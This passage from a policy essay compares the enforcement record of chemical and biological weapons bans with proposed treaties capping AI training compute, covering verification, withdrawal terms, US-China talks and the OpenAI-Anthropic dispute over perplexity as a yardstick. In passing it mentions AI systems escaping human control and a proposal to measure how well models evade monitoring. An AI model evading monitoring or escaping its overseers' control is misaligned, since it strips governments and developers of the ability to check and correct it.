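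Fear of penalties explains the timing in Syria better, since the known sarin attacks stopped after the American missile strike of April 2017. Writing just after that strike for Good Authority (2017), Price blamed the return to sarin partly on weak responses to earlier chlorine attacks. He also suggested that Assad was encouraged by the American secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, who had said that Syrians would decide Assad's future. Tillerson's remark cannot explain the return to sarin, because he made it on 30 March, six days after a sarin attack that the OPCW later attributed to the government. The longer record of weak responses remains a plausible cause. Price also wrote that "Norms depend on punishment of those who violate them", so his account overlaps with the penalty explanation.

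Price's best evidence is how other governments have responded to violations. They largely ignored Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, and Price adds that they had long tolerated gas more readily outside the industrialised world. After Ghouta they forced Syria to give up its declared arsenal, although some 100,000 deaths from other weapons had brought no comparable action. The United States and its allies later bombed Syria over its use of gas. Violators therefore have more reason to fear punishment than Iraq did in the 1980s.

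The taboo may also have done harm. Michelle Bentley's *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. Price responded to the worry that condemning gas might excuse other killing by saying that no country had been considering intervention before the chemical attacks, so the focus on gas had not displaced any.

In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019), Price still thought that the taboo was holding overall. He judged it by the nature of the violations, how other states reacted, how well practice matched belief, and the strength of the institutions behind it. But E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* points out that commentators declared the norm reinforced even though the threatened strikes after Ghouta never came and prosecutions looked unlikely. Both sides have a point, because many governments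 can sincerely condemn a weapon and still be unwilling to sacrifice much to punish its use.

Researchers would need to find a state that wanted the weapon, expected to escape punishment, and still refused to build or use it to show that the norm restrains a government directly. Some parties may fit this description, but they are hard to identify because a government that decides against a secret programme leaves no factory for inspectors to find and no scientists who might defect. It also has little reason to disclose that it wanted the weapon.

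## What the record implies for agreements to limit advanced AI

No treaty limits how capable a state's AI systems may be, but researchers have drafted several that would. They fear that very capable systems could escape human control, help someone engineer a pandemic or upset nuclear deterrence. Their drafts mostly limit computing power, or compute, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count.

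### Three proposals for a limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a worldwide ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of compute. It also provides for emergency plans, whistleblower protection and negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a cap in more detail. It measures compute in floating-point operations, which are single calculations by a chip. An international body would start monitoring a training run at 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a week. Its staff could examine the training data under rules that protect trade secrets and personal information. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same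 chips. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do rather than the compute used to train it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a threshold. Governments would either use licences and export controls to control who can get the chips, or set rules for the hardware itself.

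On paper, a cap treats all parties alike because it applies to training runs, not to categories of states, but existing models complicate this. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using systems trained before the agreement, because many are already public and nobody could recall them. They would ban only modifications to these systems that use more than 10²³ operations of further training. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, required its parties to destroy the weapons they had.

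Some of the strongest models are not public. Anthropic has three unreleased models dating from August to November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Unless a treaty covered such models, a country whose companies had already trained them could keep them while everyone else promised not to build equally strong ones. A cap worded to apply equally to all countries would then be closer to the nuclear treaty, which lets some countries keep weapons that the others promise not to acquire.

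The pause button would be even less equal if it relied on export controls, because the few countries that supply advanced chips would decide who could buy them. Non-aligned states objected to the Australia Group's controls on biological equipment for the same reason.

### What governments have said about equal treatment

China's government declared in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. This declaration does not commit China to accepting equal limits, and Beijing could cite it against any cap that preserved an American lead.

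A government that wants to stay ahead in AI has little reason to accept the same cap as its closest rival. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. About a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he meant relations as a whole.

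So far the United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, both set up at their September summit. It is unclear which incidents would count, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council still calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), so neither government has had to say whether it would accept an equal limit.

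### Lessons from nuclear and other weapons treaties

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, American-Soviet arms limits, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had missed secret sites. This is limited evidence of reliability, because the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

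Good detection also did not keep the agreements in force. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a strong detection system. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

Baker thinks states could verify limits on AI training if they prepared well. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and software. They should start with a modest system and extend it, as nuclear inspectors did when they moved from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities. But Baker warned that governments would probably accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a relatively low priority.

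*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five arrangements, including the biological and chemical conventions, and also concluded that verification is essential. It found that agreements often give technically advanced states extra power and offer other members benefits for joining. The IAEA's board, for instance, reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry. An AI treaty could copy this approach, holding all members to the same prohibitions while reserving some board seats for states with advanced AI.

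Wasil and colleagues call inspection powers "vital" to the OPCW, and they are right about the declared stockpiles. But inspectors did not find Russia's Novichoks, and official findings against Syria did not make Assad comply.

### Finke on reputation and withdrawal

Earlier drafts mostly left open how a limit on AI should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses this for a compute cap between the NATO states and China that leaves out some weaker AI developers. He assumes that no party can halt another's AI development. The great powers would then have few material reasons to comply, mainly the damage to their reputation if they cheated. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, but he is unsure they will.

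The weapons record suggests that reputation is a weak restraint on a great power. Russia's reputation suffered badly after the Salisbury poisoning, but all the evidence indicates that Russia later used tear gas in Ukraine. A government that other states already distrust has less to lose by breaking an agreement, and one that expects AI to make it dominant may think it will not need their trust.

Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

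He bases the four-month notice period on how long data centres take to build. A country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest such facility so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. If the outsider finished building before the notice period ended, a signatory could lose its lead before it was free to respond.

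Four months' notice is slightly longer than the biological and chemical conventions require, and shorter than the landmine ban's six months. Notice helps the remaining parties most when the departing state needs time to benefit from leaving. Finland, for example, had no anti-personnel mines and has to build them. The United States and China already have large data centres, so either could prepare a training run during the notice period and start it the day the period ended, giving the other parties little time to respond beyond the notice period itself.

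Finke would drop the right to withdraw from an AI agreement if no country outside it could build frontier AI, partly because he thinks the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But according to his own survey, several parties broke that treaty's limits, which makes it a poor model. He concedes that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention even though it could have withdrawn, so a right to withdraw does not prevent cheating, but removing it would leave states with no honest way to leave.

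### Where AI is harder to limit than weapons, and where it is easier

Advanced AI is worth more to governments than germ weapons were, which makes it harder to limit. Even many Soviet defence officials doubted that germ weapons were useful, whereas AI could bring both military strength and economic growth. A cap on AI would therefore be what Downs and colleagues call a deep treaty, which needs heavy penalties. Leaders would be less tempted to cheat if they came to believe that a system built in secret might escape their control. Finke assumes that signatories would take this danger as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, but Trump's remarks about leadership suggest that the US government does not yet.

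Civilian cover is at least as much of a problem for AI as it was for germ weapons. Biopreparat had to pose as a pharmaceutical agency, whereas a data centre that trained a banned model could also serve millions of real customers. A compute cap avoids one difficulty with the general purpose criterion, because inspectors would check the size of a training run rather than its purpose. But the cap would also ban harmless large runs, which would give businesses and scientists good reason to oppose it.

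Suspicion between rivals would also be harder to manage under an AI cap. The KGB told Soviet scientists for years that the Americans were cheating, but never found a site where they were doing so. A government with similar suspicions about AI would have less time to check them before deciding whether to cheat too, and would have to trust the other side's companies as well as its officials. The new incident channel might prevent a misunderstanding about an accident, but it would not show either government that the other was keeping to the cap.

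The biggest difference between the weapons bans and an AI agreement is how quickly a violator could benefit. The Soviet programme stayed hidden for more than fourteen years after the ban took effect, and nobody has shown that it gave Moscow a usable advantage. The OPCW took almost five years to attribute the attack on Douma. In AI, Finke puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only about seven months.

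Progress may also be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict unseen text after their initial training, and finds that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that pace, four months bring as much improvement as about 28 months did before. The exact rate is uncertain because the figures come from one company and a small set of test data. But even at half that pace, an investigation as slow as the one into Douma would end long after the violator had gained its advantage.

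Sites for training large AI models would be easier for inspectors to find than biological weapons laboratories. A gigawatt-scale data centre is a huge building that uses as much electricity as a city. Governments might also agree to declare such sites. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

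However, seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, and developers may not need the largest data centres. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Scaled up, the figure from Scher and colleagues implies that about 16,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in ten weeks. That many chips are still far easier to spot than a few fermenters, but the difference shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

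Punishing a leading AI power would be about as hard as punishing Russia, and harder than punishing Syria. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and few countries could afford to stop trading with either. The United States and its allies can restrict China's supply of advanced chips, but other countries have less leverage over the United States.

Finke mentions proposals to give each party a key that the others' AI infrastructure needs to run, so that any party could shut that infrastructure down by withholding its key. Parties could then penalize a violation quickly and without a vote, which neither weapons convention achieved. But every government would have to let its rivals switch off some of its most valuable computers. Iraq kept inspectors out of presidential palaces partly because it feared what they would learn, and letting a rival shut down computers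 is a larger concession than allowing an inspection.

### The dispute over a yardstick

Any limit also needs a measure that developers cannot easily manipulate. Two American companies disagreed about a proposed measure in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower figure is better. Researchers often express the same quantity as pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

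Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) describes the drawbacks in detail.

The first drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

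Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, because changes in training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time at a limit to find better ways to train.

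Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the capability scores itself, but outsiders have made some of the same objections. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a useful measure, but points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining and that scores vary with the training data and with how a model splits text into units, which makes companies hard to compare.

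Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger but harder to verify. Finke describes the same trade-off in choosing conditions for raising a cap. Governments faced a similar choice with oil tankers and required ballast tanks that inspectors could see. Chips are as easy to count as tanks, but a fixed compute cap restricts AI development less every year as training becomes more efficient. An AI treaty would probably need to limit compute and use capability tests to decide when to tighten or relax the cap.

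This dispute is between companies, and a government can order a company to submit to an audit and fine it for lying. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six AI companies have already signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. No authority has similar power over the United States and China. If two companies in one country can disagree over a measure, a state accused of breaking a treaty could dispute it for years.

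### Fair terms and enforcement

Fair terms matter most for getting states to join. The landmine ban did a lot of good without the United States, Russia and China, but an AI cap without the United States or China would leave out one of the two leading developers. China has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it seven months behind, and the United States has little reason to sign one that lets China catch up while American companies wait. Both would have to find the terms tolerable, and that depends on fairness as well as power.

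If other countries stayed outside the agreement, one of them could become the rival that Finke's withdrawal clause is meant for. Wasil and colleagues suggest that shared access to safe AI could give these countries a reason to join. Albin and Druckman found that fair distribution was associated with more substantial agreements in multiparty talks, which offers some support for this idea, though they studied only ten cases.

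An agreement also needs lasting support. Many states without nuclear weapons resisted stricter inspections because the nuclear powers had not disarmed. A cap that froze one country's lead indefinitely would invite the same resentment. Finke suggests that if unanimity is too difficult, a subset of the parties could decide when to move to the next phase. That might be practical, but the excluded parties would have a fair complaint and might later be reluctant to help punish a violator.

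Verification and penalties matter more once a leading state is tempted to cheat. Russia broke a rule that applied equally to all parties for the small benefits of a nerve agent or a tear gas grenade, and a secret lead in AI could be far more valuable. The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons while the Soviet Union secretly built them, because the weapons were of so little use. A country that stopped training larger models while its rival continued might lose much more, and might not discover the violation in time. An AI cap without inspections would therefore be riskier for honest parties than the biological convention has been, however fair its terms.

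A government can also use fair inspection rights to block inspections if the parties leave the details until later. Russia did this in the 1990s, when it used reciprocity to keep its military laboratories closed. The United States and China would probably insist on equal access to each other's data centres. Before the cap takes effect, they should settle which sites inspectors may enter, how soon and with what equipment, because a government under suspicion has a reason to prolong the negotiations.
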